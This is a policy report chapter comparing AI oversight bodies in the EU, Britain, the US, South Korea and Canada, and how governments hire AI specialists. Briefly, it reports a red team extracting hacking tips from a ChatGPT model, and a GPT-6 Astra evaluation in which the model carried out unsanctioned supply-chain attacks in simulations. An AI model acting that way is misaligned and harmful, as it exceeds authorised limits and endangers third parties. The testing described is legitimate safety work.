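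The Google case suggests that the Commission will punish an American company when it is confident in its legal position. Its record under the Digital Services Act also suggests this, since it opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect. But none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year, even though the Commission had a larger team than it has for the AI Act, with years of experience in competition cases. A slow start under the AI Act would therefore be normal, and isn't good evidence of timidity or incompetence.

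The evidence that the Office lacks skill, rather than staff, is still indirect. Posts stayed empty for too long, the plan for computing power is unclear, and the Office is generally seen as still building its expertise. A better test will be whether it uses its power to evaluate a model. In November the signatories of another open letter were still urging the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. An evaluation needs specialists and computing power, but it takes less political courage than a fine because it doesn't accuse anyone of a breach. If the Office tests models and the Commission ignores the results, the obstacle is probably political, but if the Office has still only asked for documents after another year, a shortage of technical capacity becomes the more likely explanation.

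## What have Britain, the United States and other OECD members built?

Britain's approach is almost the reverse of the European Union's. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, compared with about 38 people in all in the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, but the institute cannot order developers to do anything. The United States has a smaller institute of the same kind with a good reputation for skill, but since April 2026 it has lost two directors and stopped publishing its results. Among other members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, South Korea has both a binding AI law and an institute. Canada has an institute, but the bill that would have accompanied it failed.

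### Britain's testing institute

The AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, according to *Director AISI*, its job advert from June 2026. It is led by two equals, a Chief Research Officer responsible for the science and a Director responsible for policy, national security and operations, so on paper a policy official can't simply overrule the researchers.

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares these facilities with other researchers, but the arrangement is still much clearer than the AI Office's. The institute has reason to want the computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports its warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

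The institute also supports work outside government. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. This support increases the number of people who can test models, including people other governments might hire.

### What its testing has changed

The best-documented effects are on developers' safeguards. The institute's red team simulates attacks on AI systems by trying to get models to give dangerous answers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team then shares its findings with the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team.

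The companies' own documents support this account. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. This is better evidence than a recruitment advert, because developers gain little by crediting a government with finding their mistakes.

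The effect of the fixes is harder to judge, and Davies makes only modest claims about it. A company decides for itself whether to repair a flaw, how thoroughly, and whether to delay a release in the meantime. A list of reported flaws shows that the testers were good at finding them, but a regulator would also want to know how many remained at release.

Effects on policy are easier to see but harder to attribute to the institute. In April 2026 it tested Mythos and found it substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) recounts that ministers then wrote to business leaders about the growing threat. The letter also followed Anthropic's own announcement, so ministers might have written something similar without the tests. But the tests let them describe the danger using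 results from their own staff, without relying on a company with a product to sell.

The institute's advice reached the prime minister even more directly in November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out their view of how fast AI was advancing. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham cited the letter when calling for an agreement on AI among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

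Burnham was already under pressure to act. In September, Anthropic researchers had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, and a former minister had called for a treaty. The letter may have strengthened a decision he was going to make for other reasons. Still, he repeated a technical judgement without leaving out its uncertainty, which heads of government rarely do, and that counts in the institute's favour.

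New law has come more slowly. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The institute is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents cause an incident. These measures would give officials more information after something goes wrong, but they don't address how the institute gets access to models.

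### When a developer declines

According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of only a few organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Anthropic withheld a model within the next three months.

The model was Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also described the exclusion as the company's decision. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported the government's reply that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra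 before its release only the week before. That was a reasonable point about the institute's general standing, but it gave nobody in Britain any information about Mythos 5.1.

Later that month the White House became involved, wanting American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them, "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

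On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The Cabinet Office said tests of the latest models were under way after work with the developers and the US government, so Britain regained access in about a month by negotiating.

Its skill probably helped it get access. A developer gets free testing from some of the best testers available, and would rather learn of a flaw from them than from a criminal. But this incentive is weakest when testing matters most, because a company that expects an embarrassing result has the most to gain from keeping the testers out. The European Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses, but it has far fewer people to use that access.

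A British law requiring access would close part of the gap. It would not remove the American objection, and a developer could respond by releasing its models late in Britain or not at all. Engineers who now discuss flaws freely with the red team might also start answering through lawyers, as companies do with regulators that can fine them. Nobody knows how much harm that would do. After September, though, it is hard to argue that the voluntary arrangement is dependable.

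### Independence inside a ministry

The institute is part of a government department and has advertised for a director who can secure developers' cooperation "while maintaining independence and public trust". Those aims can conflict, because if the institute publishes a damaging report about a company, the company can refuse to provide its next model.

The AI Security Institute doesn't seem to have softened its reports much so far. On 28 September, three days after the news that OpenAI might withhold models, it published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which found that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It has also published an account of the incident during its own testing and of the security work it still has to do, which is embarrassing for a security body. Outsiders can't see what it chose not to publish, but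 an institute that was mainly trying to please developers or ministers would not have published these reports.

The institute has been less forthcoming with Parliament. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that it had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members were away. He wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The complaint is small, and a scheduling problem may explain it, but Parliament is one of the few bodies that can question the institute in public, and very few MPs could judge its technical work without its help.

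### The regulators that do have powers

In Britain, existing regulators, such as those for finance, communications, medicines and data protection, hold most of the power to punish. The government decided in 2023 that they should apply a common set of AI principles within their remits, and it did not create a new AI regulator. Financial supervisors therefore oversee a bank's use of AI, and the medicines regulator oversees medical devices that contain it.

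This plan assumed that the regulators had the skill to carry it out. A year earlier, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had examined whether they did in *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022). Its researchers interviewed staff at regulators and found that readiness varied a lot and that many regulators were short of AI knowledge and skills. They recommended a shared hub of expertise, so that a small regulator would not have to hire a full team for an occasional case.

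The study predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what regulators know now. The argument for a shared hub still holds, because a regulator that sees three difficult AI cases a year can't keep a machine-learning specialist busy but still needs a good one for those cases.

In 2024 the British government offered regulators £10 million to build up their AI capabilities. The House of Commons science committee called this clearly insufficient. Many regulators had to share the sum, which is less than a sixth of what the testing institute now receives every year. Ofcom, the communications regulator, was better placed than some and said that year that it had about 60 AI experts. Its new duties over online platforms had probably already forced it to recruit technologists.

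Official evidence since then mostly concerns what regulators have done, which is an imperfect guide to their skill. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for a wait-and-see approach to AI. The same month ministers wrote to the Bank of England about AI-driven innovation, and Breeden and Woods (2026) replied in April in *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*. A wait-and-see approach could result from a lack of specialists, a belief that existing rules already cover the risks, or pressure from ministers who want innovation. An audit that counted specialists and tested their skills would help distinguish between these explanations.

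Britain has therefore put most of its new money into an institute that can examine models but can't enforce anything, and much less into the bodies that can enforce the law. They can work together, and Transformer reports that the institute's findings feed into regulatory regimes. But the institute concentrates on the most capable models and the most serious risks, so a regulator investigating whether a small lender's credit model discriminates needs a different kind of help.

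### One American institute under three names

The American counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, changed the US AI Safety Institute's mandate to focus more on national security and foreign AI, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of September 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is now Trump's preferred term for AI.

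The work changed less than the names. Two sources told Transformer that the centre had kept testing frontier models throughout. It is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But its duties have grown. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* mentions seventeen tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gave it, from testing foreign models to developing voluntary standards.

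| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel developers | None | None |
| Staff in mid-2026 | About 200 | Less than a third as many |
| Funding a year | £66 million | About $15 million, including a loan |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, and interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Formal position | Inside a ministry | Under the director of NIST |
| Results of model tests | Often published | Not published since June 2026 |

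### How much money would be enough?

Of the $15 million, Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The rest comes from a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, half of which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts towards the year's budget. Press reports that give the budget as $10 million leave out the loan.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wrote to Congress with about two dozen other organisations, put NIST's total appropriation at $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for AI. The centre therefore gets less than a fifth of NIST's AI money.

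The Institute for Progress estimated that a limited version of the centre, which could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. A version that could do all seventeen tasks would need at least $84 million. The think tank spoke to evaluation organisations, estimated the staff for each task and priced each employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads such as facilities and administration. It then added 10 percent for other costs, and on top of that 10 percent for contracts and 8 percent for computing.

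At these proportions, a budget of $84 million would pay for about 185 people, $26 million for about 57, and the current $15 million for about 33. The full version would be roughly the size of the British institute, whose staffing the think tank used as one of its benchmarks. The estimate therefore shows what a centre of that size would cost in Washington, but it is not independent evidence that about 200 people is the right number.

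The allowance for computing looks low, at less than $6 million of the $84 million. The British institute's warning about low-budget tests suggests that a centre with many evaluators but little computing power could underestimate what models can do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious centre. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Much of the difference comes from security. Some tests require a model's full weights, and a government computer holding them would be a target for foreign intelligence services. The memo suggests a fairly small cluster, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but better protected than any existing data centre or AI company. Without such a cluster, the centre couldn't safely hold the weights,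 so it couldn't run its most thorough tests.

Both estimates come from organisations that want the centre to grow, and both cover the cost of a list of tasks but not what the public would get for each extra million. These weaknesses don't matter much, because even half of the lower figure in the Federation's range would be more than twice the centre's present budget.

Politicians have moved some way towards these figures. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027, close to the limited version, in a request it prepared before Mythos showed how well AI could carry out cyberattacks. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million, the most the chamber's rules allowed. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

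### Skill that nobody has to listen to

More money wouldn't necessarily give the centre more influence. The centre seems to have tested one of two models, Mythos and Fable, a few days before the administration imposed export controls on both, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. According to Transformer, the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. It came out of a struggle among the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. The centre again played a marginal role when the administration later delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

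The US government can act quickly against a developer. It frightened Anthropic without any AI statute. But companies can't predict decisions that depend on who is influencing the president that week, and a developer that expects such decisions will put its effort into lobbying rather than better tests.

The British institute's influence also rests partly on personal ties. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute has kept its standing through at least one change of prime minister, with Burnham taking office in July 2026, while the American centre has fared much worse under a single president.

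### A missing director and a halt to publication

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The replacement, Chris Fall, who had held senior research posts at the Energy Department and in the Navy, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent one within weeks, but the permanent post was still empty in November.

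The government made less of the centre's work public in the same months. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter to two White House officials, published in full in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd argued that public findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe products. The centre had, for example, reported serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a warning that companies could use when choosing a model only because it was public.

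Publication matters even more for a body without legal powers, because bad publicity is the main penalty it can impose on a careless developer. Once the body stops publishing its assessments, a developer can ignore a poor one without losing customers.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. On 2 June Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The NSA has extensive cybersecurity expertise, which Budd's letter praised. American technical capacity may therefore be moving to agencies whose work outsiders can't see, with the government as a whole losing very little of it.

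This explains why the government might classify cyber results, but not a halt to everything, including assessments of Chinese models that American businesses were using. Budd asked for publication "to the extent possible", which allows for withholding dangerous details. The British institute already publishes findings about cyberattacks in a form it considers safe.

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked officials at the US centre for AI safety to report informally to a White House office (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and NIST's website still describes the centre as reporting to NIST's director. Critics told the AP that the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the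 centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a council of science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership". According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the Force has four leaders and no statutory authority. The administration has also asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, but has not explained how it will monitor them.

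In Britain, the institute's closeness to political leaders looks like a strength, because its advice reaches people who can act on it. The institute also publishes its findings, so researchers, journalists and opposition politicians can compare them with what ministers say. Nobody outside the American government can now make that comparison for the American centre. The centre's findings may be reaching the White House unchanged, but the public has to take this on trust from an administration that has already removed one director within a week.

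The uncertainty may eventually damage the centre's skill as well. In Gailmard and Patty's model, specialists stop investing in their jobs if they can't use what they learn or expect to lose their posts. People have left the centre, and at the end of September none of the six teams on its careers page was hiring, though a tight budget could explain that just as well. The House bill would write the centre's role into law, making it harder for any administration to shut it down or ignore it, but a president could still choose not to read its reports.

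### South Korea and Canada

South Korea has both a testing institute and an enforceable AI law. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect in January 2026. It lets the science ministry demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to stop or correct a breach. The testing institute opened in November 2024 inside a large state-funded electronics laboratory, with plans to grow to about 30 staff. It evaluates and studies AI systems but leaves enforcement to the ministry. If its researchers find a serious problem, they can report it to officials who can issue an order, an option their British counterparts mostly lack.

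The Act's weak point is its penalties. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A fine this small wouldn't deter the developer in the earlier example, which could save €60 million by skipping a safety programme, even if the institute caught every breach. South Korean companies may comply anyway, because they depend on the ministry's goodwill in many other matters and care about their reputation at home. Foreign developers have less reason to, though the Act requires large ones to appoint a local representative whom officials can contact.

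Canada tried to create both an AI regulator and a technical institute, but set up only the institute. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have created duties for AI companies and an official to enforce them, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Canadian AI Safety Institute had opened two months earlier, with C$50 million over five years. That is about US$7 million a year, half of what the American centre has, and much of it supports research by outside academics. Funding them may be a sensible use of a small budget, since Canada has excellent AI researchers, but it leaves the government with few testers of its own.

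Small institutes could draw on the work of larger ones. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April 2026 that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Many governments had become interested after Britain tested Mythos, and Britain planned to publish guidance on evaluating models that July. Canada can use British methods and free software straight away, but it can't share Britain's access to unreleased models as easily, because developers grant that access voluntarily and Britain was struggling to keep its own in September.

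## Why is it hard for governments to hire AI specialists, and what has worked?

An engineer at the top of the EU AI Office's normal salary scale earns less than half of what large AI companies typically pay in Europe at the bottom of their senior range. Low pay makes hiring hard, but it is only part of the problem. Some public bodies have hired good people on salaries that any AI company could beat, and at least one has ended the year with more than half its budget unspent.

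### The pay gap

*Regulating AI Agents* compares base salaries for senior technical jobs:

| Employer | Base salary a year |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some above $724,000 |

The EU figures come from the Commission's official salary grades, and the British ones come from civil service pay bands and the institute's careers site. The company figures are less reliable because they come from the salary websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, mainly for offices in London, Dublin and Munich. METR is based in California, so its salary range partly reflects American pay.

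Base salaries don't include company shares, which can be worth more than the salary itself. Transformer reports that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. But the comparison also leaves out tax, and EU officials pay very little. If an official on $109,000 paid 15 percent in tax and a company engineer on $241,000 paid 40 percent, they would take home about $93,000 and $145,000. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the one in the table.

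The EU range doesn't cover the most senior posts either. The AI Office offered its lead scientific adviser about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or at least €162,000 a year, according to RegImpact's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). The post still stayed empty for most of a year despite that salary.

No government is going to match the companies' pay, so comparing the two public bodies is more useful. The lowest British salary in the table is higher than the highest EU one. The AI Office pays engineers and lawyers on the same scale, while the British institute pays its policy staff only $49,000 to $74,000 and adds a "technical talent allowance" to its technical staff's base salary. Raising pay for one scarce occupation is fairly cheap. If the allowance were worth $80,000 a head, it would cost $8 million a year for 100 people, less than a tenth of the institute's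 budget.

The British institute has also recruited from other governments. At least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier left the institute for the AI Office. These moves help the body that hires, but they don't increase the total number of specialists working for governments.

### Obstacles that money doesn't remove

AI companies hire quickly. The people the British institute wants are used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The AI Office takes several months to hire, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while waiting.

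The AI Office's latest recruitment round illustrates why hiring takes so long. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) set an application deadline of 8 September 2026 for about 40 enforcement posts, which the Commission hopes to fill during 2027 if the budget allows. Applicants must register in a general EU staff database and fill in a separate form. When a post comes up, officials search the forms for the best matches, who may then have to sit a computer-based multiple-choice test. Everyone must pass this test to get a contract job at that grade, but passing doesn't guarantee an offer. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six.

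Someone who can test a frontier model for dangerous cyber capabilities has little reason to go through the government hiring process for a one-year contract unless they care a great deal about the work.

Applicants must also be EU citizens and know a second EU language. Transformer describes informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which slows hiring further. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said the pool of European AI talent was very small and many of these people had moved to the United States or cities such as London and Paris.

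Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But security clearance can keep foreign experts away from some of the work. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from Toronto could start testing models straight away but might have to wait years to discuss classified results.

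Rules meant to keep recruitment fair can also make it harder to hire specialists. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, says that name-blind applications and standard interview panels can make niche technical talent harder to identify. These rules make it harder for managers to favour their friends. But without a name, recruiters can't look up a researcher's papers and code, which are often the best evidence of what they can do, and a panel without a specialist can't tell whether a confident technical answer is a good one.

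Wallich also mentions rigid promotion ladders. If the only way to earn more is to manage people, an excellent evaluator eventually has to stop evaluating or leave.

### An AI team that couldn't spend its budget

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the British civil service, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that the department in charge blamed the underspend mainly on recruitment delays in its response to a freedom of information request. The Incubator had 46 staff in June 2025, against the 70 that ministers promised in February 2024.

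Official figures are similar. A minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), put the headcount at 43 full-time equivalents in September 2024, so the team had grown by about three people in nine months.

It doesn't seem to have lacked applicants, since a recent set of adverts had drawn nearly 250. Its average salary of £67,300 was almost double the civil service median, though far below what AI companies pay. The department denied having trouble hiring and said finding the very best people can take time.

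Salaries for unfilled posts explain only part of the unspent money. The Incubator spent £3.7 million on staff. At the same cost per head, a full team of 70 would have cost about £5.6 million, so the unfilled posts account for less than £2 million of the £7 million left over. The rest may have been for projects that couldn't start without staff, or the budget may have been too big from the beginning.

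The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence had about 60 people by July 2026, most from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page. It doesn't regulate anybody, so no company escaped scrutiny because of its hiring delay. But a new regulator under the same hiring rules could easily lose its first two years the same way.

### The American hiring drive

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) searched public records for evidence that US federal bodies had carried out 45 AI requirements imposed by two executive orders and a 2020 law. As of late 2022, it could verify fewer than 40 percent. About 88 percent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so.

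Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions and a shortage of expertise, committed leaders and staff. They cited an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, compared with 60 percent into industry. Their method would have missed anything agencies did but didn't publish, so the true compliance rate was probably somewhat higher.

Agencies soon improved, at least at publishing required plans. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, found that 30 of 35 large agencies had published the plans required under newer rules by October 2024. Only 5 of 40 had published the earlier kind. The plans and the groups of agencies differ, but the improvement is too large for those differences to explain fully.

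New specialists probably weren't the main reason for the improvement. Of the publicly named chief AI officers, 89 percent already had another senior job, and only one agency had hired from outside government. Pressure from the White House may have mattered more, and Stanford HAI's *Tracking US AI Executive Order* reports that more agencies complied after its researchers began tracking them publicly. An agency can publish a plan if a senior manager pays attention, but it usually needs engineers to carry the plan out. Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, 28 described barriers to using AI responsibly, and a lack of resources and expertise was among the most common.

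President Biden's executive order of October 2023 launched an "AI talent surge" to bring specialists into the federal government, and many people applied. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reports that the US Digital Service, a team of technologists who work across government, had 507 applicants with AI or related skills and expected to hire eight. Across all its programmes, the government had made at least 172 AI-related hires by the end of March 2024 and planned more than 570 others by September 2025, excluding the Defense Department. Agencies said they needed another 350.

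These numbers are a poor guide to regulatory skill, because "AI and AI-enabling" jobs included lawyers, programme managers and recruiters. Much of the work also involved using AI in government, for example to speed up permits.

The government gave agencies direct hire authority, which lets them hire faster by skipping the usual rating and ranking of candidates. Only about 30 percent of the AI job adverts used it. Agencies may not have had people who knew how to use it. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that agencies' personnel offices typically can't focus on technical hiring.

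Audits found mixed progress. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the government had met all 13 of the AI management and hiring requirements it checked. Many of these were preparatory steps, such as setting up a council or issuing guidance. An earlier GAO audit had found that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office, still had no proper job category for AI work. Without one, it is hard to know how many AI specialists an agency has or whether it is losing them.

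Daniel Ho, who worked on the 2022 count, warned in February 2024 that without this basic work the surge could become a "talent blip" (quoted in Nextgov/FCW, *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue*, 2024).

### The cuts and the new recruits

The hiring surge was brief, mainly because the next administration dismissed the recruits. The White House had counted 250 AI hires by October 2024, according to Lawfare. Former officials said that most of the more than 200 experts recruited under Biden were gone by April 2025 (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*).

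Many federal AI specialists were easy to dismiss because they were new. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* explains that recent hires were still on probation when the Trump administration began its cuts in February 2025. Quick cuts to the workforce could therefore remove the government's newest skills first, whether or not the administration intended it.

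The losses went well beyond AI. More than 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications staff left the federal government in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). The personnel office, which is now trying to hire technologists again, lost 35 percent of its own staff between the end of 2024 and March 2026, HR Dive reports.

The US government's main programme is Tech Force, which started in December 2025 and places early-career technologists in agencies for two years. The goal for the first group was 1,000 people. By May 2026 the programme had hired roughly 200, but only 10 had started work. About 500 had started work by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding, and another official said that the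 legal preference for veterans made hiring difficult. His agency then put him on leave temporarily.

Reaching 500 in under a year is respectable by government standards. But even the full 1,000 would replace only about one in twenty of the technology staff who left in 2025, and people at the start of their careers will rarely be able to challenge a frontier developer's safety case alone.

Newhouse (2026) points out in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the personnel office has also returned to methods the Biden administration used, such as job adverts shared by several agencies. These methods may well be good, but an experienced engineer who saw what happened to the last group of recruits now has a reason unrelated to salary to refuse a government job.

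### What has worked

The clearest success is in Britain, where the AI Security Institute persuaded the civil service's regulator, the Civil Service Commission, to relax the hiring rules. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the commission can make exceptions when the service needs them. In 2024 the institute's department argued that the institute had to start work urgently and needed skills that nobody else in government had.

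The Commission responded with "Class Approvals", which let the institute recruit a small number of people into certain kinds of role without the usual competition, provided it followed agreed conditions. Candidates had to go through several technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission monitored how the institute used the approvals. When the institute showed that it could be trusted, the Commission raised the number of exceptions the institute's department could use. It has since offered the approach to other organisations and publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

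The institute's technical applicants now send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews. The process is still quite demanding, but nearly all of it relates to the job. The EU's multiple-choice test also filters applicants, but the AI Office learns much less from it about whether they can evaluate a model.

The Commission doesn't say how many people the institute hired this way or how much time it saved, and both bodies have an interest in calling the experiment a success. The best outside evidence is a comparison with the Incubator. Both teams began in November 2023 and belong to the same department, yet the institute has more than 100 technical staff while the Incubator has about 60 people in all. But the institute also had far more money and could offer early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the freedom to publish.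 Those attractions probably contributed as much to its growth as the faster hiring did.

Keeping specialists is a separate problem from hiring them. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join the institute, where he was chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, was its research director. Both have since left those roles, according to the institute's careers page, which still quotes them praising the work.

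Fixed terms are another common solution. They suit people who want to spend two years in government but not a whole career, and they often come with simpler hiring rules. In the United States, the talent surge let agencies make temporary appointments of up to four years. But short terms increase turnover. An agency with 40 evaluators on two-year terms has to replace 20 of them every year to stay the same size, compared with about seven on six-year terms. This is especially awkward for the European Commission, which may have to defend an evaluation in court years later, when the person who ran it may have left.

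The US Digital Corps hired early-career technologists for two-year fellowships that led to permanent federal jobs. This was sensible because agencies could try people out and still plan to keep them. But permanent jobs only help if they are secure, and the dismissals of 2025 put that in doubt.

Secondments, in which people work for the government for a while and then return to their old employer, can bring in experts who would never apply for a civil service job. They work best when that employer is a university or another public body, as with the supervisors whom American thrift regulators borrowed in 1986. A secondee from an AI developer might know the most about frontier models, but would then return to a company the agency oversees.

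### Does moving between government and industry make officials softer?

The same worry applies to anyone who used to work for a developer or hopes to work for one. Research on other agencies partly supports both sides.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on 284 cases of misleading accounts. Those who later joined law firms had, on the whole, stronger results than the others. For example, they recovered a larger share of investors' losses and more often named the chief executive as a defendant. This suggests that lawyers did not generally go easy on companies to win private-sector jobs, probably because law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win. However, there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

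In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and to other firms they might have wanted to join. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. Other researchers later cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

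These findings can both be right because the incentives in the two jobs differ. A securities lawyer can show skill by beating a company in a public case, while a patent examiner who rejects an application annoys the applicant and impresses hardly anyone.

The prospect of a job at an AI company may affect an agency's staff differently depending on their work. A red-teamer who finds a serious flaw in a model has demonstrated a skill that AI companies pay for, so hoping for a job at one of them may make that person try harder. An official who decides whether a developer's promised safeguard is good enough is more like a patent examiner, and may be tempted to go easy on a potential employer. Because there are very few frontier developers and they hire constantly, this official's most likely future employers may be the companies being judged.

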